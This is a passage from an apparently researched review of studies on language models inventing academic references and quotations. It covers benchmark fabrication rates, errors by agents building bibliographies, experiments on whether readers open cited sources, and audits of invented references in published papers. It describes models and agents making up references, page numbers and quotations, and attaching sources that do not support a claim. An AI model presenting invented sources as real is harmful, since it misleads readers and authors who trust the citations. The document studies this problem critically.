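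The first author's name probably also appears much more often in the training data, because other papers repeat it in their text, as in "Smith et al.", while the co-authors appear only in full reference lists. Niimi likewise found that GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors at lower citation counts than other details. Niimi also found that the model had hardly learned years, whereas Topaz and colleagues found that the year was correct 95.8% of the time. But their figure covers only papers for which the model also gave the correct identifier, and these are presumably the ones it recalls best. When the identifier was missing or wrong, the year was correct only 65.0% of the time.

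### Why benchmarks give different rates

In the GhostCite benchmark, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them. Naser checked 69,557 references in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI.

| Study | Models | Task | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | supply the reference missing from a passage | 10.2% | 98.4% |
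| Xu and colleagues | 13 | list a fixed number of papers in a field | 14.2% | 94.9% |
| Naser, strict matching | 10 | suggest papers on a topic | 11.4% | 56.8% |
| Naser, looser matching | 10 | the same | 9.3% | 23.8% |

All three studies tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. Its rate was 14.2% in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the lowest of the models tested, and 28.9% in Naser's with strict matching. In the biomedical test, only 45.4% of its answers named a real paper with a working identifier. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. A model that can choose any papers in a field can name famous ones it has memorised, but a particular sentence in a medical paper may need an obscure source. The biomedical test is closer to asking a chatbot to fill a gap in a draft.

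The measured rate also depends on how a study defines a hallucinated reference. Naser scored each reference out of 100 for how well it matched a catalogue record and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. A second check of 75 references that scored from 65 to 79 found that 71 were genuine. Counting that group as real lowers the overall rate from 42% to 17%. Most of the references that scored below 80 are therefore closer to altered references than to fabricated ones. Only 6% of those below 80 bore no detectable resemblance to a real publication.

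The subject and date also make a large difference. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the average rate was 28.8% for research on language and computation but 80.2% for digital libraries. It rose from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. Models can't have memorised papers that appeared after their training, but they will still write a recent date when asked for one. Naser similarly found that all ten models invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The gap averaged 19 points (74.1% against 55.0%), although both rates are strangely higher than the overall rate of 42%.

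Xu and colleagues required models to return a set number of references in a fixed format, which left little room to decline. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), an earlier paper on the GPT-4.1 experiment, warns that such a format encourages a model to make up entries. Rates from these benchmarks are best used to compare models on the same task, not to predict how often a user will encounter an invented source.

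Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references, and the software found none in the ten models' 3,030 answers. Naser takes this to mean that requests cause the problem and that models have no tendency to invent references on their own. However, the software counted a passage as a reference only if it had at least two of three features: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and an identifier or volume and page numbers. A sentence such as "Smith (2019) showed that the method works" has only one. The result shows that these models do not add full references unprompted, but they may still have mentioned studies that do not exist.

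### Invented quotations

None of these benchmarks covers quotations, which are harder to check on a large scale because the full text of the source is often behind a paywall. A model can attach an invented quotation to an accurate reference, so a model that rarely fabricates references may still often invent quotations.

A model without access to the source writes a quotation the same way it writes a reference, by continuing the text with likely words. A quotation is harder to get right because it has more words. If a model gets each word right 99% of the time, it will reproduce a 30-word quotation exactly about 74% of the time. At 90% per word, this falls to about 4%. (These rates are hypothetical, and the calculation treats the words as independent.) Famous sentences appear so often in the training text that a model may have memorized them, but a paragraph from an ordinary court order probably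 appears once or twice, if at all.

The model can usually imitate how judges write, however, which may be why the sentence Deloitte's review attributed to "Justice Davis" could pass for a real one. The *Noland* brief shows how many fabricated quotations a single document can contain, but it can't be used to estimate a general rate, because the case is known for its fabrications.

Giving the model the source helps, but in 2022 GopherCite still miscopied about a quarter of its passages when its developers did not force it to quote exactly. Current models probably copy better.

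### What search changes

Most chatbots can now search the web and attach links to their answers. If the software takes a link directly from the search results, the model cannot have invented the page. The model can still attach the link to a sentence that the page does not support, and this error is then more likely than an invented source.

Web search helps prevent invented references only if the model uses what it finds, and a model with a search tool can still write a reference from memory. When Xu and colleagues switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning, the rate of invented references did not fall consistently across models. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to give a confident answer.

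Legal research tools search a database of cases before they answer. Naboulsi quotes a study that found error rates of 17 to 33% in commercial ones. He or she lists these as rates of fabrication, but the errors probably include citations of real cases that do not support the answer, since a search of a case-law database mostly returns real cases. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, mentions an older benchmark in which the best systems gave complete supporting citations for only about half of their answers. Neither result is comparable with the human rate of major errors, about 8% of quotations, because an answer can contain many citations and a single bad one may be enough to make it fail.

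For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) collected 1,517 references from nine consumer chatbots in July 2025. They graded each source from 1 to 4 on several qualities and gave references that did not exist or would not open the lowest grade for accuracy and relevance. Average accuracy ranged from 2.27 for Alibaba's Qwen to 3.25 for ChatGPT. The grades rate the source and how well it fits the question, so a reliable page on the right topic could score highly without containing the claim attached to it.

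The number of references also varied, with little relation to the evidence. Claude gave exactly ten for every question, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1. Claude's fixed number looks like a software setting, so a reader who takes ten links as a sign of a well-supported answer is probably being misled.

### Errors in references that agents have looked up

AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools, now search for papers and write the reference lists of manuscripts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested how accurately models write references with web search. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for entries in BibTeX, a standard format for storing references. The models used web search for 97.4% of the entries.

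Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct, though 83.6% of the individual details were right. Most of the errors were omissions (10.1% of the details), and only 1.8% of the details were inventions with no identifiable source. Another 1.0% belonged to a different paper or to another version of the same one. Even the title, which was in the request, differed from the record in about a fifth of entries, mostly in minor ways.

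The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The gap was even larger for page numbers, at 93.2% against 41.4%. Well-known papers should have had little advantage if the models had simply copied what they found, and Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the models rely heavily on memory even when they search. The search itself may explain some of the difference, because new papers are harder to find and fewer websites list their details. Gemini's accuracy was only about 10 points lower for the recent papers, compared with 39 for Claude, so a better search tool may solve part of the problem.

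The models listed authors more accurately than in the biomedical test without search. All the surnames were correct in 79.6% of entries. When the first author was right but the full list was wrong, the most common error was a shortened list rather than invented names.

Szeider shows where the remaining errors enter. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Some agents had only web search. Others could search DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications. Of these, some wrote each paper's entry themselves, and others had software copy it from the catalogue into a file. Szeider ran each version three times.

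| Result | Web search | Catalogue, agent writes the entry | Catalogue, software copies the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search, the agents sometimes replaced a correct detail with a more familiar one, such as changing the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. They also made up page numbers when they could not find any. A proofreader would have little reason to suspect either error. Next-word prediction makes such replacements likely, because a common name is a more probable continuation than a rare one, even when the rare one is on the page.

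The agents that wrote entries from the catalogue introduced no false details, but they left out a lot. Copying the entries with software avoided both false details and omissions. Rao and Callison-Burch had similar success when they let the models revise their finished entries against publishers' records, which raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. Separating the search from the revision worked better than having the model do both at once, which made it more likely to replace correct details with wrong ones.

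Using software to copy the entry does not help if the agent has chosen the wrong paper, which happened about as often with the catalogue as with web search. The descriptions were deliberately vague, and an agent working with a person could have asked which paper they meant. If it picks the wrong paper without asking, it produces a flawless entry for a real paper that the writer never intended to cite.

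## From 2025: Tests of whether people check the sources they are shown

The evaluators misled by approval training had the source in front of them, but ordinary readers have to open a link or search for the work. From 2025, researchers published experiments, browsing records and surveys on how often readers do this. Most people who see a citation trust the answer slightly more and never open the source.

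### False links in search answers

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) saved nine AI-written answers from Google Search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and showed them to 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. They randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group of 814 people saw the answers with all references removed, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The trust score was the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

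References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. Both effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The increase in trust is less than a tenth of the ratings' standard deviation.

To test false references, Li and Aral replaced one link in seven of the nine answers, using a broken link in five and a link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the reference group saw three of those seven answers, chosen at random, with the false link and the other answers with their original links. The false link lowered trust by 0.021 points and willingness to share by 0.008, but neither change was statistically significant.

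Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust whether or not they are valid. Their data support this but don't rule out a small difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a false link on trust runs from a loss of about 0.05 points to a gain of 0.01, so a false link could remove up to half of the trust that references add. The other links in the answer were unchanged, so a participant who opened one of those would have found a genuine page.

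Li and Aral did not change the other two answers because Google's versions were already wrong. The answer on how governments fight inflation included tax cuts and higher government spending, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the references still significantly raised trust in this answer, although the article's title should have been a warning.

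Participants spent less than a minute on each page, including the time to rate the answer. When an answer had references, they spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks. If every extra click was on a link, they opened about one link for every three answers. They spent the most time on the first answer, so Li and Aral checked whether a false link there lowered trust in it. The difference was only 0.028 points. But this comparison uses a single rating from each of 785 people and is too imprecise to rule out that a fair number of them noticed the false link.

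### Citations unrelated to the answer

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a research website and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. For "valid" citations, software searched Google for the finished answer and took the top results, so nobody had confirmed that those pages supported the answer. "Random" citations were web addresses from earlier participants' questions. Participants saw each citation as a number in brackets and had to hover over it to see the address.

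Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones, but most of that difference probably had nothing to do with the citations. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). In the rest, random and valid citations looked exactly the same. For those few checks to lower the average by 0.27, each would have had to lower a score by nearly three points (0.27 ÷ 0.098). Yet answers with random citations that participants had checked still averaged 7.55, and checking one did not lower trust in later answers. The 87 people who saw random citations may simply have been less generous raters than the 110 who saw valid ones.

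The claim by Ding and colleagues that even random citations raise trust has the same problem. By their figures, random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citation (0.39 − 0.27). Individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than 2 points, so a gap this small could easily be chance.

They also found no significant difference between the rating of 7.55 for checked random citations and the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking might therefore remove the trust that a bad citation had added. But some of the 193 checked answers had valid citations, so the 7.55 should be based on fewer than 193 ratings. The true rating for checked random citations could be anywhere from about 0.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher than the rating for answers without citations.

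A larger difficulty is that participants chose when to check. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who linked trusting someone with not monitoring them. On this view, the people who check are the ones who already have doubts. Participants had chosen the questions, and some must have known enough about the subject to find an answer odd. Those participants would be more likely both to check the citation and to give a low rating, whatever the check showed. Suppose they would have rated these answers 7.2 without any citation. A rating of 7.55 after the check would then mean that the random citation had raised their trust. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to decide at random which citations each person must check.

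Some of the 193 checks may have been accidental. Among people who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Five citation numbers give people more to be curious about, but they are also easier to touch with the mouse by accident.

### How often people open a source

Browsing records avoid a problem with experiments, whose participants know they are being studied. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used March 2025 records from 900 US adults who had agreed to let software log their web visits. These adults made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to such pages, which is roughly 160 clicks from the whole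 panel that month.

The true rate could be somewhat higher, because Chapekis and colleagues reconstructed the search pages in April, by which time some summaries may have changed, and recorded only the first three sources. People can also check a summary by opening an ordinary search result, but they opened one in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% against 16%). The gap remained after adjusting for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but this doesn't prove that the summaries caused it. Many of these searches needed no check, because little depended on the answer.

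People open few sources even when they are asked to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania, who found large differences in the quality of chatbots' references, also watched 12 undergraduates use the nine chatbots. The students had to evaluate the accuracy of each answer but were given no instructions about the references. ChatGPT's references had the highest rates of hovering, at about 22%, and of clicking, at about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and the students accepted answers without checking even from Qwen, whose references had the lowest grades for accuracy. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the task should have encouraged checking, so everyday rates are probably lower.

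People describe themselves as more careful than the browsing records suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verify answers sometimes but not always, 39 people said they never do, and 14 said they always do. These answers are compatible with the browsing records, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully claim to do it sometimes. Also, the most common method was to look for more information online, which would not count as a click on a cited source.

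The survey suggests that people choose what to check. More than half said they checked to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) or before passing them on (52.2%), and 38.9% checked when the subject was important. As a group, they neither agreed nor disagreed that checking takes too much time. Warren and colleagues separately interviewed eight users, one of whom said that in a rush she would probably not click on a source, because "I would have to do extra work".

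### Reviewers and authors

Xu and colleagues asked researchers how carefully they check references when reviewing conference papers, in the same survey in which most researchers said they download their references. Of the 30 who answered, seven said they check the references carefully, 18 skim them and five do not look at them, so 76.7% do not check thoroughly. With so few reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 59% to 88%. The team recruited respondents through social media and by emailing authors and conference reviewers, and people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

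When reviewers who look at the references were asked what they look for, 28 chose missing related work, and only about ten chose whether the papers exist. Six had never clicked on an identifier in a submission to see whether the cited paper was real, and nine rarely did.

The survey also found that 24 of the 30 (80%) had never suspected a submission of containing fake references, but most reviewers may never have been given a submission that contained one. Ansari uses data from GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, which searched 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them (about 1.1%). At that rate, a reviewer who read 20 papers would have about a one in five chance of encountering a fake. If fakes are more common in submissions than in accepted papers, reviewers have missed more fakes than this rate suggests.

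GPTZero's data can't show how often reviewers miss a fabricated reference, because they don't include papers that reviewers rejected after finding one. To measure the detection rate, researchers would have to plant false references in manuscripts, legal briefs or medical summaries and count how many reviewers, lawyers or doctors report them. Li and Aral showed planted references to the general public, and Xu and colleagues only asked reviewers about their habits.

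Authors gave answers that seem to conflict. Of the 75 who use AI tools, 65 (86.7%) said that when an AI gives them a perfect-looking reference, they always verify it outside the tool. Yet 41.5% of all respondents had pasted in entries without checking them: 26 people did so rarely and 13 often. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that people overstate their diligence. That is plausible, but the two questions cover different behavior. An author can look up every reference that a chatbot suggests, find the paper in Google Scholar and paste in Google's entry without reading it. Such an author would catch a fabricated reference but could still copy a wrong title.

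Thirteen of the 75 AI users (17.3%) said they had cited a paper that an AI suggested without reading the full text. When asked what they would do about a suspicious reference in a published paper, respondents said in 48 of 108 answers that they would ignore it, or verify it privately and take no further action. Other readers may therefore not benefit when someone checks a reference and finds that it is fabricated.

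### When checking is worth the time

Checking references can be slow. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references that it could not match, and a team of 16 people needed about a month to check them. The team completed around eight references per person per working day. Two people examined each reference, so each person made around 16 checks a day. These were the difficult cases, and the team presumably had other work. An ordinary reference takes much less time if a search finds it at once.

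If it takes 2 minutes to check that a reference exists and 15 to check that it supports the claim (both numbers are guesses), a paper with 40 references would need 80 minutes for the first check and 10 hours for the second, which is more than most reviewers have for a whole paper.

Whether a single check is worthwhile depends on its cost in time, c, the probability p that it finds a fault, and the loss L that finding the fault would prevent, also measured in time. The check pays for itself if p × L is greater than c, or

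L > c ÷ p

The table applies this to three kinds of reference, using error rates from the studies of each. It assumes that a check always finds the fault.

| Reference | Check | Time | Chance of a fault | Worthwhile if a fault would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Claude Sonnet 4.5 without search | existence | 2 minutes | 13% | 15 minutes |
| In an accepted NeurIPS paper | existence | 2 minutes | 0.05% | 65 hours |
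| In a published medical paper | support | 15 minutes | 8% | 3 hours |

The first rate is from the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues. The second is 100 fakes among about 194,000 references, assuming 40 references per paper. It is probably too low, because it includes only the fakes that GPTZero found. The third is the human rate of major quotation errors.

On these figures, it is reasonable for a reviewer to trust that a paper's references exist. It is not reasonable to put a chatbot's references into a report without looking them up, unless an invented source would take less than 15 minutes to put right, and Deloitte's took far more than that. Checking whether a source supports a claim is worthwhile when an important decision depends on the claim, and can be skipped for most other claims.

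The calculation is less reassuring when one person does the checking and another bears the loss. A reviewer spends the two minutes, but a false reference mostly harms later readers, who may spend hours looking for a paper that doesn't exist or believe a claim without support. A reviewer can therefore have good reason not to check, even if checking would benefit readers as a group. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for making sure that references are genuine. This is efficient if authors do the work, because they should already have the source open, but it fails when a chatbot has supplied the reference and the author has never opened it.

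When checking every reference is impractical, the best ones to check are those that the conclusion depends on or that look strange to somebody who knows the field. If one fails, the rest of the list is worth examining, because the 53 NeurIPS papers contained nearly two fakes each on average. Passing a spot check is weaker evidence about the rest of the list, since a small sample will often miss a single fake in a long one.

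### Warnings and easier access to sources

If time is the obstacle, a better display of the sources might help. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested four layouts with 372 people, who wrote a short essay on a question such as universal health care with the help of an AI assistant. They had to exchange at least four messages with it and cite at least four different sources. The layouts showed the same details of each source, namely its title, website and a short extract, in different places:

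| Layout | Hovers over source details | Sources opened | Total reading time | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List hidden behind a button | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| Card that pops up over the citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| List below each answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Sidebar next to the text | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

(All figures are averages per person, and "opened" counts repeat visits.)

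People hovered far more when sources were visible, but they opened the most sources when the list was hidden, perhaps because they had to click to find out what a source was. The pop-up card may have satisfied people's curiosity without their opening the source. People who had the card opened about one source and cited at least four, so they never opened most of the sources they cited. Even people with the hidden list spent little more than a minute reading sources in a session that typically lasted 23 minutes.

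He and Liu found no difference between the layouts in how much people trusted the assistant. They also had a language model grade the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the hidden list when the assistant cited few sources, and higher when it cited many. The switch came at very roughly 18 citations. None of the sources were deliberately false, so the experiment can't show whether any layout helps people catch a fake.

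Warnings seem to change people's opinion of an answer more than they encourage checking. Another group in Li and Aral's experiment saw answers with coloured highlighting, green where Google had found similar content online and orange where it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours, so most of the drop must have come from the orange-only answers.

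People also spent five seconds less on a highlighted answer and clicked less. Li and Aral had removed the references from these answers, so this result doesn't show that the warning discouraged people from checking sources. The participants may have used the colours instead of checking, which is reasonable if the colours are accurate. But Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers and also reject more correct ones.

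Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one chatbot answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, which was either correct or incorrect. Some answers had a label giving the chatbot's confidence, and others had icons for its sources. Both had a small effect on people's opinions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the label. The experiment measured how the labels affected people's opinions, but not whether anyone would have checked further.

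The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to see an extract from the source next to the claim, because it showed them exactly what the chatbot had relied on. WebGPT and GopherCite used quotations in much the same way, and the calculation above suggests why this could help. If an extract cut a support check from 15 minutes to one, the check would be worthwhile for any claim where a serious error would waste more than about 13 minutes, instead of three hours. As in those systems, software would have to copy the extract from the source, and anyone checking an important claim would still need to open the source to see what the extract left out.

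## 2025 and 2026: Invented references in published papers

Authors and reviewers look up so few references that some invented ones reach print. Several teams have tried to count them, and two estimates for the same archive of medical papers differ about twentyfold. The estimates differ largely because nobody can directly count references to works that do not exist.

Failing to find a cited work does little to prove that it was invented. The software may have misread the reference, the author may have mistyped the title, or the work may be a thesis that no catalogue lists. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how much such failures can distort a count. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing work. The corrected version, from November, puts the share at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

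The original software read the references from PDF files and often lost the spaces between words. When it joined an identifier to the text that followed, it could not find the combined string and labelled the identifier invented. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. At least 652 were to real works, and another 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably fragments of tables and captions. The software also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 references that really were fabricated.

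### Subtracting the ordinary failures

Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide which references were invented. They measured how often searches failed before chatbots were common and how much more often they fail now. Their data cover 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers are preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, and the rest are a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. Each reference went through up to four steps:

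1. Software looks for the title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matches 95.1% of references.
2. A language model removes entries that are probably not academic works, which leaves 2.33% unmatched.
3. The software extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeats the search. This leaves 1.54%.
4. It looks for the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passes if Google Scholar has a clear match, or if several papers cite a work with the same title.

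The share of references that failed all four steps was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that level as ordinary error and any excess since then as invented references. Suppose 1.0% of references failed before 2023 and 1.4% fail now (these figures are made up). They would then estimate that 0.4% of references are invented. That is four of every 14 failures, but nobody can tell which failures are the invented ones.

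| Repository | Main subjects | Excess, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% amounts to about one invented reference for every seven papers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors had by then begun to use AI search tools and AI research assistants that add citations themselves, but did not test this explanation.

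They estimate 146,932 invented references in the four repositories for the whole of 2025. This number is less exact than it looks, because it assumes that the trends up to August continued to December, and because nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they appear to have multiplied the sample's result by ten. The SSRN figures are also hard to reconcile. If 767 references are 1.91% of the total, SSRN had only about 40,000 references that month. That is roughly a tenth of its monthly average, assuming its data span the same years as arXiv's. Either the data for that month were incomplete or one of the two figures is wrong.

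Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound. They count only invented titles, so they miss references that pair a real title with invented authors. The Google Scholar step also misses an invented work once several papers have cited it. But the estimate would be too high if ordinary failures have become more common since 2022, for example because authors now cite more new work that is not yet in the catalogues. They got similar results when they varied their method in several ways.

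### Checking references one at a time

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead classified individual references. They collected 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had made available between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, they checked the 97.1 million (77%) that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article. Software compared the title in each reference with the title PubMed holds under that number. A language model then screened out mismatches that looked like abbreviated titles or formatting problems, and the team searched four catalogues for the remaining titles. They called a reference fabricated only if its title was in none of them.

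Their system flagged 4,046 references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one flagged reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers examined a sample of 500 and agreed with the system 91% of the time, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 are probably fabricated. The letter doesn't estimate how many fabricated references the system missed.

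The Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues probably missed most fabricated references. It found half as many in more than three years as Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. For the end of 2025, the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of them were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

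The most likely cause is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented article has no PubMed number, so a reference to it can have one only if another article's number was attached to it. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) pointed out that few journals ask authors for these numbers. Publishers or the archive probably add them with matching software. If so, an invented reference would usually match nothing and end up among the 23% of references that nobody checked. Topaz and colleagues describe that group as mostly websites, books and other works that PubMed does not index. This is compatible with the commenter's explanation, because only 1.2% of the group would have to be invented to account for all of Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

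The standard of proof also differs. Topaz and colleagues discarded doubtful cases, such as a shortened title that resembled a real one. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured includes anything that made searches fail more often after 2022, such as real titles that a chatbot had reworded beyond recognition.

A third count suggests that the Lancet figure greatly understates the total. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by the journal *Nature* and Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. The software ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references were, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, seven times the Lancet rate for the same year, and a few hundred more publications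 had some risk of invented references but were not checked by hand. If the rate holds for all academic publishing, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 are affected. However, the sample covered every subject, so it does not directly test either biomedical estimate.

### Computer science conferences

Computer scientists have audited their own conferences most closely, partly because those conferences publish their papers openly. Xu and colleagues used software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The software flagged 2,530 references. Most of these were real works or non-academic sources such as websites, but 739 (29%) were invalid. Xu and colleagues could not trace 603 of the invalid references to any work, and the other 136 were altered references to real papers. At least one invalid reference appeared in 604 papers (1.07%).

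In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences on language technology. Their software checked references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, and they searched by hand for every one it could not match. They found 295 papers with at least one invented reference, 154 of them from the latest conference, EMNLP 2025. They stopped checking each paper after finding one invented reference, so these figures count affected papers rather than invented references.

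A single unmatched reference was weak evidence that a paper contained an invented one. Only 5% of papers with one unmatched reference did, compared with 61% of papers with four unmatched references and all papers with nine or more.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared papers from four high-performance computing conferences before and after the arrival of chatbots. The 2021 papers cited no untraceable or heavily reworded titles, while the 2025 papers cited 38. The 2025 papers also had 46 references in which most of the named authors had not written the cited work. All four conferences required authors to disclose any use of AI, but no paper disclosed using it for references.

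| Audit | Papers | Affected in earlier years | Affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | biomedicine | 0.04% (2023) | 0.22% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | language technology | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |
| Bienz and colleagues | high-performance computing | 0% (2021) | 3.7% |

The rows are more useful for tracking change over time than for comparing fields, because each team defined an affected paper differently. Xu and colleagues, for example, included altered references, while Sakai and colleagues looked at only some of the references in each paper.

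Bienz and colleagues expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve, because they tried to get one from ChatGPT 5 and failed. The published record does not yet show a decline. In the Lancet audit, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers was 11% higher in early 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025, though the 2026 figure covers only seven weeks and authors had written most of those papers with older models. Models released in 2026 still fabricated about a third of references in the biomedical test without web search.

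### Which papers are affected, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues argue that invented references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent or very careless ones. Editors therefore cannot deal with the problem just by finding the worst papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. The pattern is similar in arXiv and bioRxiv.

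On SSRN, by contrast, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points. If these papers list as many references as the average SSRN paper, which has 64, each contains at least 32 unmatched references, and together they would account for more than half of SSRN's excess.

A small number of papers can contain a disproportionate share of the invented references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two, so the other 9% must contain between 19% and 37% of all the fabricated references. In one of those papers, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Of the 13 invented references that İlter found, 11 were in two papers.

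Authors who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers the last author, often the senior member of the team, had published by 2022. In arXiv the number was 62% lower for papers with invented references than for others from the same field and time, and in PubMed Central it was 27% lower. Small teams and single authors also had higher rates of invented references. By 2025 the less experienced authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group, and Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that AI helps inexperienced researchers produce more papers. That is plausible, but they did not match the comparison group for career stage, and beginners' output usually grows faster than established researchers'.

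Some of the names in invented references belong to real people, who receive credit for work they never did. In arXiv papers, Zhao and colleagues compared these people with those who wrote real works cited in the same field and month. The people named in invented references had 69% more publications and 58% more citations, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a man's name. Next-word prediction would produce this pattern because it favours common names.

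### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv moderators briefly screen each preprint before it appears, but they do not set out to check its references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Still, 78.8% of invented references passed moderation, because moderators accept most manuscripts. If both figures describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts held about 6% of all references but 21% of the invented ones. Moderation therefore removes invented references more often than real ones, probably because invented references tend to occur in manuscripts with other faults.

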